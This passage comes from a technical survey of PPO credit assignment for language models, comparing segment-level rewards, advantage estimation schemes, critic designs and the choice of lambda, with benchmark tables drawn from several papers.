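$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t \hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if token } t+1 \text{ starts a new segment} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Inside a segment the decay factor is 1, so the critic's intermediate predictions cancel. Besides the baseline, only its predictions at segment boundaries remain.

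A new segment starts wherever the model gave the sampled token a probability below 0.2. Unlike the entropy rule, this rule depends on which token the model sampled. If the distribution has high entropy but the sampled token's probability is at least 0.2, only the entropy rule starts a new segment.

**The bias bound.** Gong and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on the bias at the start of a response of $T$ tokens. They assume that every segment has $M$ tokens, that $M$ divides $T$, and that the critic's error grows with distance from the end, staying below $a\,e^{(T-t)/b}$ for positive constants $a$ and $b$. The proof also takes the error at the very end to be zero. Then

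$$|\text{bias}| \le a\,e^{T/b}\left[1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/b}-\lambda}\right].$$

Ordinary GAE is the case $M = 1$, and the bound falls as $M$ grows. The 1 in the brackets comes from the critic's error in the baseline, which does not bias the policy gradient, so only the fraction matters. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and an illustrative $b = 100$, the fraction is 0.83 for ordinary GAE and 0.18 for 20-token segments.

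Most of that improvement comes from decaying less often, though, and raising $\lambda$ in ordinary GAE could produce the same gain. A per-token $\lambda$ of 0.9974 gives the same total decay over 20 tokens as a single factor of 0.95, which makes the fraction 0.20. The bound also compares worst cases and leaves out noise, so $\lambda = 1$ would always be best by this measure.

**Results.** Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 17,000 math problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They compared SAE with PPO at $\lambda = 1$, with GRPO, and with an adaptive rule that raises $\lambda$ for longer responses, $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.2L)$ for a response of $L$ tokens. All the PPO runs started from pretrained critics. The scores are accuracies in percent on four sets of competition problems:

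| Method | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | BeyondAIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 40.98 | 38.54 | 30.21 | 77.56 | 17.62 |
| PPO, adaptive $\lambda$ | 38.89 | 35.42 | 25.42 | 78.39 | 16.33 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 38.76 | 34.79 | 29.17 | 74.85 | 16.25 |
| GRPO | 38.08 | 35.42 | 27.50 | 74.10 | 15.31 |

The GRPO scores come from step 400, before its training became unstable, and the others come from step 600. A two-point lead is modest for tests this small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so SAE's lead on AIME 2024 is about one problem. But SAE also beat GRPO and PPO at $\lambda = 1$ with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters and on coding and science questions, so its lead is less likely to be luck.

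The location of the boundaries seems to matter. In preliminary experiments, segments of equal length did not improve sample efficiency, even though the bias bound covers exactly that case. The probability cutoff mattered less, since SAE beat the baselines on the 4-billion-parameter model at every value tested from 0.05 to 0.9.

To check the advantage estimates directly, Gong and colleagues also sampled 32 continuations from the start and 32 from the end of selected stretches of text. They took the difference in average reward as each stretch's true advantage. SAE's estimates correlated with this reference better than ordinary GAE's did at any $\lambda$ they tried. The reference gives every token in a stretch the same value, so the comparison tests how credit is assigned between stretches, not within them.

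### SAE applied to segment rewards

These experiments used a single correctness reward on the final token. Nobody seems to have combined SAE with segment rewards, but its recursion shows what would happen if the two used the same segment boundaries.

The reward does not decay within a segment, so last-token placement gives every token the segment's full reward, and the even split gives tokens the same declining shares as at $\lambda = 1$. Under both rules, a token $m$ segments earlier receives the reward multiplied by $\lambda^m$, because all the shares cross the same $m$ boundaries. The table shows the direct sums for the running example at $\lambda = 0.95$, without KL or critic terms.

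| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAE, last token | 0.47 | 0.49 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GAE, even split | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| SAE, last token | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
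| SAE, even split | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

With SAE, the even split and last-token placement give the same credit at tokens 1, 3 and 8, where the segments begin. This holds even with a poor critic, so any difference in answer length would need a cause other than the credit for starting another segment. There is also much less reason to use the even split, since last-token placement already carries the whole reward back to the start of the segment without reducing the credit for later tokens. Last-token placement therefore looks like the better choice for SAE.

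Repeating a segment's reward at every token would still multiply that reward by the segment's length. With SAE, the first token of a 20-token segment would directly receive 20 times the segment reward, compared with 12.8 times under ordinary GAE at $\lambda = 0.95$.

If SAE kept its own probability-based boundaries, some would fall inside the reward model's segments, and rewards would decay slightly at each one. Reusing the entropy boundaries avoids this and adds no computation, because the software has already found them.

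### Can the critic supply the missing credit?

A critic helps at $\lambda < 1$ only if its predictions move in the right direction as the text unfolds. In October 2026 Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested this for models that reason toward an answer a program can check. The recursion for GAE gives the difference between the advantages of neighboring tokens:

$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = \delta_t - (1-\lambda)\hat A_{t+1} .$$

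When the only reward comes at the end, $\delta_t$ at every earlier token is the change in the critic's prediction. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantages of neighboring tokens differ by exactly this change. At lower values of $\lambda$, a token's advantage is a weighted sum of the changes ahead of it, where a change $l$ tokens later has weight $\lambda^l$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the nearest 20 changes carry about 64% of the total weight in a long response, so errors in these nearby predictions can outweigh the actual reward.

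To measure the errors, Wang and colleagues stopped each response at nine points and sampled 128 continuations from each to estimate the true chance of success. They checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the true chance between neighboring points. An ordinary PPO critic for Qwen3-8B-Base got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than guessing. In one response, a false claim about the solutions of an equation cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's prediction rose by about 4.

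Their remedy, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), changes how the critic forms its prediction. When the reward is 0 or 1, the true value of a partial response is its probability of success. By Bayes' rule, each new token adds an amount to the log-odds of success:

$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log\frac{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})} .$$

TPPO's critic outputs one number at each position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total to a probability with a sigmoid. It trains only on the final outcome, with a cross-entropy loss. With eight responses per prompt, TPPO's average accuracy on seven math benchmarks was 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base and 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 34.6% and 37.5% for ordinary PPO. TPPO also outperformed PPO at policy $\lambda$ values of 1, 0.95 and 0, although at $\lambda = 0$ it used value differences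 over whole segments and gave every token in a segment the same advantage.

The gains in accuracy are much larger than the improvement in tracking. When both critics learned from the same fixed policy, TPPO's critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. The sigmoid probably accounts for part of the benefit because it keeps predictions between 0 and 1. An ordinary critic can predict a value above 1, which gives even a correct answer a negative advantage. An ordinary critic with a sigmoid and the same loss improved on PPO but still fell short of TPPO, so adding up the outputs helps too.

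TPPO cannot be applied directly to segment rewards, because their sum can be negative or well above 1 and so has no log-odds. Wang and colleagues list dense rewards as an open problem. Their measurements are weaker evidence against a critic that learns from rewards every 10 to 20 tokens than against one that learns from a single reward thousands of tokens away. Still, near-chance tracking is a good reason not to assume that the critic supplies the missing credit.

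### Choosing λ

Most of the evidence on $\lambda$ comes from math problems with one final reward. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) varied the $\lambda$ used for the policy's advantages while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and kept the critic's $\lambda$ at 1.

| Policy $\lambda$ | AIME (%) | GPQA (%) | Codeforces (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
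| 0.90 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1.00 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

They recommend a $\lambda$ of at least 0.95 but less than 1. But setting $\lambda = 1$ nearly matched the adaptive rule in Gong and colleagues' experiments, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that lowering $\lambda$ further below 1 steadily reduced the reward PPO achieved in RLHF.

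Training speed may explain part of the disagreement. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve, so that any failure to reach nearly full reward would expose a flaw in the training method. They used a variant of PPO that limits absolute changes in token probabilities. Training was stable at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 0.99$ it was unstable until they restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. With further fixes, the model learned fastest at $\lambda = 0.99$, but its accuracy on a held-out test peaked early and then fell. Training at $\lambda = 1$ was slower but avoided this decline. The best compromise was a rule that adapts $\lambda$ to the length of the response.

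That rule is $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$, which Gong and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both take from *VAPO*, a 2025 PPO method for long reasoning. It keeps the weight of a final reward on the first token of a long response near $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length $L$. Qi and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives a weight of about 0.08. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, the weight falls to that level after about 50 tokens.

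Averaging over a larger batch of responses reduces noise but not bias, so relying heavily on the critic should help mainly when batches are small. Wei and colleagues found this pattern in math training. With $\alpha = 0.1$, which relies heavily on the critic, PPO fell behind GRPO at batches of about 1,000 responses or more, but with $\alpha = 1.5$ it stayed level with GRPO even at 4,096.

Segment rewards strengthen the case for some decay. Yuan and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ values near 0.95 come from games and robot control, where rewards accumulate over an episode and make returns noisy, whereas a single final reward does not accumulate. Segment rewards do accumulate, so results favoring $\lambda = 1$ with a single reward may not transfer to them. With 40 segments of 15 tokens, last-token placement, and independent rewards of unit variance, the direct sum of rewards at the first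 token has a standard deviation of 6.3 at $\lambda = 1$, 3.2 with SAE at $\lambda = 0.95$, and 0.55 with ordinary GAE at $\lambda = 0.95$. SAE is a useful middle ground because it reduces noise from distant segments without weakening a segment's own reward.

The critic's training targets can use a different $\lambda$ from the policy's advantages, and the advice on the critic's $\lambda$ is more consistent. Yuan and colleagues, *VAPO* (2025), and Qi and colleagues all recommend 1. With a lower value, the target contains the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic can match its target closely and still predict the real rewards badly. With a $\lambda$ of 1, the target at the start of each segment is also the same whether the segment's reward is placed on the last token or split evenly.

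### When placement matters

The next table gives the share of a segment's reward that reaches the segment's first token directly. The rest depends on the critic.

| Setting | Segment length | Last-token placement | Even split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | 10 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | 20 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| $\lambda = 0.99$ | 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
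| Adaptive $\lambda$, $\alpha = 0.4$, 600-token response | 20 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| SAE with matching boundaries, any $\lambda$ | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reward placement hardly matters for a segment's first token and the tokens before it if $\lambda$ is close to 1, if segments are only a few tokens long, or if SAE uses the same boundaries. It also hardly matters if the critic is accurate, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Placement matters most when $\lambda$ is near 0.95, segments are around 20 tokens long and the critic predicts poorly. Splitting the reward evenly across the segment then has a real benefit, because it moves part of the reward closer to the first token.

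The even split gives later tokens less credit at any $\lambda$. If those tokens involve real choices, it is safer to place the reward on the last token and use either $\lambda = 1$ or SAE.

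## What the value function must predict under segment rewards

When the critic's $\lambda$ is 1, its target at each token is the return-to-go. The placement rule therefore determines what the critic has to learn. Without the KL penalty, the running example gives these targets:

| Placement | Targets at tokens 1 to 10 | Standard deviation | Largest change between neighbors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
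| Last-token placement | 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| Even split | 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Repetition | −0.8, −1.4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 1.59 | 1.0 |

A single reward of 0.6 for the whole response would make the value target 0.6 at every token. With segment rewards, the target changes as each reward drops out of the sum of remaining rewards. If each reward is placed on its segment's last token, the target changes in steps, at the start of each new segment. Splitting the reward evenly across the segment's tokens makes the target change linearly within each segment, and repeating the full reward at every token makes it swing between −2 and 3.

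### What the critic cannot see

To follow the steps under last-token placement, the critic has to detect when a new segment starts. It has the information to do this because the entropy rule depends only on the text so far and the supervised model, and Yin and colleagues initialize the critic from that model. The end of a segment is harder to predict because whether a token is the last in its segment depends on the token itself, which is not yet in the critic's input when it makes its prediction.

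Where a segment ends matters more under the even split and repetition than under last-token placement. Suppose the critic is at token 10 of the running example, the third token of a segment that will score 1.0. If the segment ends there, the remaining reward is 0.33 under the even split and 1.0 under repetition. If the segment runs to six tokens and still scores 1.0, those targets become 0.67 and 4.0. Under last-token placement, the target is 1.0 in both cases.

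The critic must also predict the segment's score before the segment ends. The even split reduces the error from a surprising score because more of the reward drops out of the target as the segment goes on. If the score has a variance of 1 and stays unpredictable until the segment ends, it adds an average of 1 to the target's variance under last-token placement. Under the even split, it adds an average of 0.44 for a five-token segment and 0.36 for a twenty-token one, assuming the critic can predict the length exactly.

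That difference is small compared with the noise from later segments. In a response with 40 independent segment rewards of unit variance, the average token has about 20 segments after it, which add about 20 to the variance of its target. So last-token placement and the even split are probably about equally hard to learn, except near the end of a response, while repetition is clearly harder. This is a prediction, because Yin and colleagues don't report the critic's errors under the three rules.

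Position-aware normalization adds another unknown because it uses the final number of segments. In the running example, the target at token 3 is 0 if the response stops after three segments. If the policy adds an exactly average fourth segment, the target at token 3 becomes 0.40, even though the text so far and its raw scores are the same.

Length matters in a second way once the policy improves and its segments average above zero after normalization. Longer answers then have higher expected total rewards, so the critic has to predict how much the policy will write. Early in training, the critic mostly doesn't need to predict this because rewards are centered near zero.

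### Value clipping and critic size

Many PPO implementations limit how far the critic's predictions can move during the updates on one batch of responses. They replace the ordinary squared error with

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\Big[\big(V(s_t)-\hat V_t\big)^2,\ \big(V^{\text{clip}}(s_t)-\hat V_t\big)^2\Big],$$

$$V^{\text{clip}}(s_t) = \text{clip}\big(V(s_t),\ V_{\text{old}}(s_t)-c,\ V_{\text{old}}(s_t)+c\big),$$

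where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction from before the updates began and $c$ is the clipping range. Suppose the old prediction is 0, the target is 1 and $c = 0.2$. Once the new prediction passes 0.2, the clipped error is the larger of the two, and it has a gradient of zero, so that token stops pulling the prediction upward. If the prediction instead moves the wrong way, to −0.3, the ordinary error is larger and its gradient pulls the prediction back.

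Yin and colleagues used a range of 0.25 with segment and token rewards and the default of 0.2 with whole-response rewards. They collected 1,024 responses at a time and updated on 128 at a time, so the critic changed several times during each batch. The critic's learning rate was $9 \times 10^{-6}$, 18 times the policy's.

A wider clipping range makes sense when targets are larger or change within a response, since the critic has more to correct. Yin and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.25, and the increase looks small. With 40 independent segment rewards, the target at the start of a response varies about 6.3 times as much as a whole-response reward, so the range would have to be about 1.26 to stay in proportion. By this estimate, clipping restricts the critic about five times more at the start of a response than it does with a whole-response reward, and slightly less at the last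 segment.

Repetition makes the mismatch worse. At token 8 of the running example, a critic that predicts 0 has to reach 3.0 under repetition and 1.0 under the other rules. A range of 0.25 covers a twelfth of the distance to 3.0 and a quarter of the distance to 1.0. If Yin and colleagues kept the same range when they tested repetition, a slow critic may have contributed to repetition's poor results.

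A critic can also be too small to learn its targets well, but it doesn't have to be as large as the policy, at least for outputs of up to 200 tokens. To save GPU memory, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with a critic based on GPT-2 base, and T5-large with a critic based on T5-base. They were following OpenAI's InstructGPT, which paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter critic. Dense rewards worked well in both tasks with these smaller critics and no value clipping in the loss.

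In both tasks, they searched over $\lambda$ values of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and chose 0.95 for the denser rewards and 0.99 for the whole-response reward. The setup with denser rewards therefore relied more on its small critic. The chosen KL coefficients also differed, so this is only modest evidence that dense rewards make a critic more useful.

The critic's target, as printed, could mislead anyone who reimplements the method. It adds up the rewards through the next-to-last token, then uses the old critic's prediction in place of the final token's reward. If each segment's reward is placed on its last token, the critic would never learn from the last segment's score. This is probably a mistake in the notation, not in the training code.

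### One value for a group of tokens

A critic can also make one prediction for several tokens. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats a group of consecutive tokens as one decision, called a macro action. By default, each group has a fixed number of tokens. The paper also tests groups of random length, groups based on grammar, and groups that end when the text becomes less predictable. The reward model still gives the whole response one score.

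The critic outputs a value for every token, and the value of a group of $n$ tokens is a weighted sum:

$$V_{\text{group}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, V(s_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i = 1 .$$

Chai and colleagues compared equal weights, all the weight on the last token, and "position decayed" weights proportional to $1/(n-i+1)$, which grow toward the end of the group. With five-token groups on a summarization task, equal weights gave the highest reward-model scores. Last-token weights gave the best consistency and fluency according to GPT-4. They used equal weights in their main experiments.

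A baseline should depend only on what came before a decision, but the group values in all three choices include predictions made partway through the group. If the critic predicts a lower value after a mistake in the group, the baseline falls too, which offsets part of the penalty.

The middle segment of the running example shows the size of the effect. Treat the segment as one group, and suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.8 before each of its first three tokens. The third token is a mistake, and the prediction falls to 0.1 before the fourth and fifth. The actual return from the start of the group is 0. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are:

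| Where the baseline comes from | Weights on the five tokens | Group value | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Equal weights | 0.2 each | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| Position-decayed weights | 0.09, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.44 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Last token only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

With last-token weights, the penalty almost disappears because the critic's input already includes the mistake. Using the value from the group's first token avoids the problem, but Chai and colleagues did not test this.

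After computing the group values, the method runs GAE over groups instead of tokens and gives every token in a group the same advantage. The group's return is also the critic's target at each of those tokens. The paper's equation for the policy update clips the probability ratio of the whole group, but the published code clips each token's ratio separately.

On summaries of Reddit posts, Gemma-2B with five-token groups reached an average reward-model score of 1.40, compared with 0.83 for ordinary PPO and −0.64 before reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred its summaries 74% of the time, though on only 50 examples. The gain on dialogue was smaller. The grouped version scored 1.55 and ordinary PPO scored 1.31, and people preferred the grouped version 52% of the time.

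Grouping also reduces how much credit decays. Both methods used $\lambda = 0.95$, but the grouped version applies it once per group instead of once per token. In a 35-token summary, the direct weight of the final reward on the first token is about 0.17 with ordinary PPO and 0.74 with five-token groups. A per-token $\lambda$ of 0.99 would give ordinary PPO nearly the same weight as five-token groups, but Chai and colleagues did not include that control. The best reward-model score on summaries came from treating the whole response as one group, which removes the decay. But a critic-free method that also treats the response as one action scored only 0.81, so less decay is probably not the full explanation.

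If the groups matched the reward model's segments, the group returns in the running example would be 0.6, 0 and 1.0. Last-token placement and the even split would give the same three returns, because GAE would use only each segment's total. The critic would no longer have to learn ramps or estimate how much of a segment's reward remained.

### A critic that predicts only at boundaries

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, May 2026) presents CARL, a method that trains models to use tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. CARL splits each attempt into stages: writing a tool call, extracting information from the result, and giving the final answer. An attempt with $K$ tool calls has $2K+1$ stages. The critic's baseline comes from the start of each stage.

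At each stage boundary, the critic predicts the probability that the final answer will be correct. A stage's advantage is the change in that prediction from the stage's start to its end, and every token in the stage receives it. For the final stage, the actual outcome, 0 or 1, replaces the end prediction. The critic's training target at every boundary is the final outcome.

With segment rewards, the same calculation would add the segment's own reward:

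$$A_j = \hat r_j^{\text{seg}} + V(s_{b_{j+1}}) - V(s_{b_j}),$$

where $b_j$ is the first token of segment $j$ and the value after the last segment is zero. If the critic predicted 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 at the three segment starts of the running example, the advantages would be 0.5, −0.7 and 0.5.

This is GAE over stages with $\lambda = 0$, so it relies completely on the critic. Kumar and colleagues chose it because, with a 0-or-1 reward and $\lambda = 1$, every stage of a successful attempt, even a useless search, gets a positive or zero advantage. Across three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, the average score on five benchmarks was 48.0 at $\lambda = 0$, 48.1 at 0.1 and 40.9 at 1.

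That result goes against the cautious advice to keep $\lambda$ near 1, probably because this critic is better. Its prediction rose after 79.4% of successful extractions and fell in 72.1% of cases where the model lost an answer that the tool had found. Wang and colleagues, using a different test, found that an ordinary token-level critic moved in the right direction only about half the time. A tool result can greatly change the chance of success, so the critic must learn a few large changes instead of thousands of small ones.

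The critic also needed training before PPO began. Kumar and colleagues trained it on the starting model's attempts at both questions it could answer without tools and questions it could not. Without this training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require two facts.

CARL averaged 42.2% on three search benchmarks, compared with 35.5% for a token-level PPO method with the same critic warm-up. The two methods also handle tool results differently, so the gap doesn't isolate the critic's effect. The test of different $\lambda$ values is less confounded.

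Entropy-based segments are harder for this design because a long answer can have 40 of them, and ten more tokens of ordinary prose usually change the expected reward only slightly. It would be safer to read the critic at segment starts but keep $\lambda$ well above 0. Segmental advantage estimation is similar, except that each token keeps its own baseline.

### Reward models as critics

Most RLHF systems train the reward model and the critic separately, though their jobs overlap. With one reward at the end, no discounting and no KL term in the reward, the ideal critic predicts the reward model's final score from the text so far. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trains the reward model to make this prediction.

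The method adds two terms to the usual preference loss. With $r_k$ for the model's output after token $k$ of an $n$-token response, they are

$$0.01\sum_{k<n}\big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_n]\big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1\sum_{k<n}\big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_{k+1}]\big)^2 ,$$

where $\text{sg}$ means that the gradient does not flow through the target. The first term is the critic's usual loss at $\lambda = 1$, with the model's own final score as the return. The second is the loss at $\lambda = 0$. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at picking the better response from the first half of each rose from 51.1% to 84.7%. Accuracy on complete responses barely changed, at 92.6% before and 92.5% after.

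Nikulkov used this model as the PPO critic with normal critic training, with no further training, and with a small set of trainable added weights (a LoRA adapter). An ordinary critic that started from a standard reward model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, while the new one was accurate from the first step. Pausing policy updates for 25 steps to train the ordinary critic first gave worse results, because the policy learned nothing from those batches.

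Using the frozen model as both reward model and critic cut peak GPU memory from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes and the time per step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. Scores from a separate reward model stayed comparable. A language-model judge preferred the LoRA version's answers 33.7% of the time and the ordinary version's 34.3%. The remaining comparisons were ties or depended on the order of the answers.

These runs show that a frozen reward model can be a good enough baseline at $\lambda = 1$, but they don't test whether it would be accurate enough at $\lambda = 0.95$. Nikulkov also put the KL penalty in the loss, because a reward model cannot predict a penalty that depends on the current policy.

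A segment reward model can't serve directly as the critic, because it scores the segment that has just ended, while the critic must predict the sum of the rewards still to come. After the first segment of the running example, the reward model's raw output is 0.80, but the return-to-go is 0. The reward model may still be a good starting point for the critic, because it has already learned to recognize good and bad segments, but it needs training to predict the return-to-go.

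The calibration set for position-aware normalization could be used to train the critic before PPO starts, with little extra work. Its responses already have segment rewards, so preparing the training data only requires normalizing those rewards and computing the return-to-go at every token. Other models wrote many of the responses, so the critic would still have to adapt to the policy.

Difference rewards fit this approach better. If a running score always equals the expected final score, the future changes in that score sum to zero on average. The ideal critic would then output zero at every segment boundary, and each segment's reward would equal its advantage. Nikulkov's intermediate scores only approximate this expectation. Early in a response, they are too low for preferred answers and too high for rejected ones. They also reflect how responses in the training data tend to continue, which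 may differ from how the policy continues them.

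## Training results for segment rewards compared with coarser and finer rewards

Yin and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) ran PPO on the same language models with rewards at several levels of detail, using a separate reward model for each level. The segment runs used the full conversion, with position-aware normalization and the even split.

### The main comparison

The experiments used three starting models. Phi-3-mini Instruct had already gone through preference training, while a version of the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.1-mini and a version of Llama-3-8B had only had supervised training. In each run, the starting model supplied the initial weights for the reward model, policy, critic and reference model. The reward models trained for one pass over Preference-700K. PPO then sampled one response of up to 1,024 tokens for each UltraFeedback prompt, going through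 the prompts twice for the Phi models and once for Llama.

The results for Phi-3-mini include a sentence-level reward:

| Reward level | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | AlpacaEval length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | Arena-Hard length (tokens) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model before PPO | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 | 25.1 | 490 | 7.33 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 623 | 7.46 |
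| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 | 32.8 | 671 | 7.51 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 593 | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 | 27.2 | 533 | 7.58 |

Segment rewards scored highest on all four quality measures. Sentence rewards were close behind on raw AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but they also produced the longest answers, and they scored below the whole-response reward once length was controlled for.

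The "sentences" in this comparison are often only clauses, because the software also split the text at commas, colons, semicolons and line breaks. Many of these clauses are probably about as long as the entropy-based segments, which averaged 10 to 22 tokens at the better cutoffs. If so, the comparison tests the placement of boundaries more than their number.

Yin and colleagues also varied the entropy cutoff and found that a cutoff of 1.5, which makes segments shorter, produced weaker models than cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25. They conclude that segments need to be long enough to carry a complete meaning. But shorter segments also mean more rewards per answer, and therefore a weaker KL penalty at the same $\beta$.

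The other two models had no sentence-level run:

| Starting model | Reward level | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | AlpacaEval length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | Arena-Hard length (tokens) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.1-mini | Before PPO | 14.93 | 10.19 | 1,271 | 14.5 | 476 | 7.00 |
| | Whole response | 19.39 | 14.78 | 1,542 | 19.5 | 524 | 7.26 |
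| | Segment | 26.19 | 23.85 | 1,795 | 28.5 | 585 | 7.49 |
| | Token | 22.48 | 19.25 | 1,687 | 23.2 | 525 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before PPO | 16.31 | 9.50 | 1,221 | 10.4 | 469 | 6.82 |
| | Whole response | 21.20 | 20.99 | 2,218 | 18.7 | 513 | 7.11 |
| | Segment | 25.11 | 28.57 | 2,264 | 30.4 | 616 | 7.15 |
| | Token | 23.84 | 20.87 | 1,744 | 26.0 | 622 | 7.13 |

Segment rewards also scored highest on every quality measure for these two models. Token rewards scored higher than the whole-response reward on Arena-Hard, by 3.7 and 7.3 points, whereas on Phi-3-mini they scored lower on both raw AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The paper's claim that token rewards generally fail to improve on a whole-response reward therefore relies on results from one starting model.

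The token and sentence results are hard to interpret because the paper describes position-aware normalization only for segment rewards and doesn't specify how token and sentence rewards were normalized. Changing only the normalizer lowered the segment model's score on length-controlled AlpacaEval by more than ten points, so a poor normalizer could explain the whole gap between the segment and token models.

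### Noise, answer length and AI judges

Yin and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, but other papers allow a rough estimate of the noise. *MaPPO* (2025), a paper on preference training, reports an average standard error of 1.15 points for its AlpacaEval scores. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, AlpacaEval scores had a standard deviation of 1.59 points across three seeds. If both figures apply to Yin and colleagues' experiments, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

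On length-controlled AlpacaEval, segment rewards beat token rewards by 3.2, 3.7 and 1.3 points on the three models, but none of these leads is convincing on its own. Averaged over the models, segment rewards lead token rewards by 2.7 points and whole-response rewards by 4.9 points. Both averages have a standard error of about 1.6 points. By this estimate, the advantage over whole-response rewards is probably real, but the advantage over token rewards is less certain.

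Answer length explains only some of the Arena-Hard results. With Llama-3-8B, the segment run beat the whole-response run by 11.7 points, and its answers were 20% longer. The segment run also beat the token run by 4.4 points, though their answers were equally long. With Phi-3.1-mini, the token and whole-response runs wrote answers of almost equal length, and the token run scored 3.7 points higher. A denser reward therefore seems to help even when answers are about the same length.

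The paper names GPT-4o as the judge for all three benchmarks, although the AlpacaEval setting it lists is for GPT-4 Turbo. Length control corrects for AI judges' known preference for longer responses, but not for a preference for a particular tone or format, and no human evaluators checked the results.

### Two hybrids that separate the reward model from the conversion

Segment training changes both the reward model and the way its scores reach PPO. To separate the effects of these changes, Yin and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini with two hybrids. One used the segment reward model but gave PPO only the average of its segment scores, as a single reward for the whole response. In the running example, PPO would receive 0.89 on token 10, before any rescaling, and zero on the other nine tokens. The other hybrid used the whole-response reward model but took its output at the end of each segment as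 that segment's reward.

| Reward model | Rewards given to PPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | AlpacaEval length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole response | One per response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Segment | One per response | 27.15 | 28.20 | 2,079 | 30.9 | 7.38 |
| Segment | One per segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
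| Whole response | One per segment | 14.39 | 6.46 | 691 | 11.1 | 6.61 |

When PPO received one reward per response, the two reward models produced about equally good policies, so the segment reward model is not simply better at scoring answers. It helped only when PPO received the segment scores separately, which added 3.9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

That gain reflects the conversion as a whole, not only the denser signal. Moving from one reward to many also replaces an average with a sum, adds normalization by position and weakens the KL penalty relative to the rewards. The hybrid shows that some part of the conversion helps, but it doesn't isolate which part.

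The other hybrid did much worse than the model before PPO, which scored 18.89% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. A whole-response reward model doesn't learn to score unfinished text. In Nikulkov's test on half-finished responses, an ordinary whole-response reward model did little better than chance.

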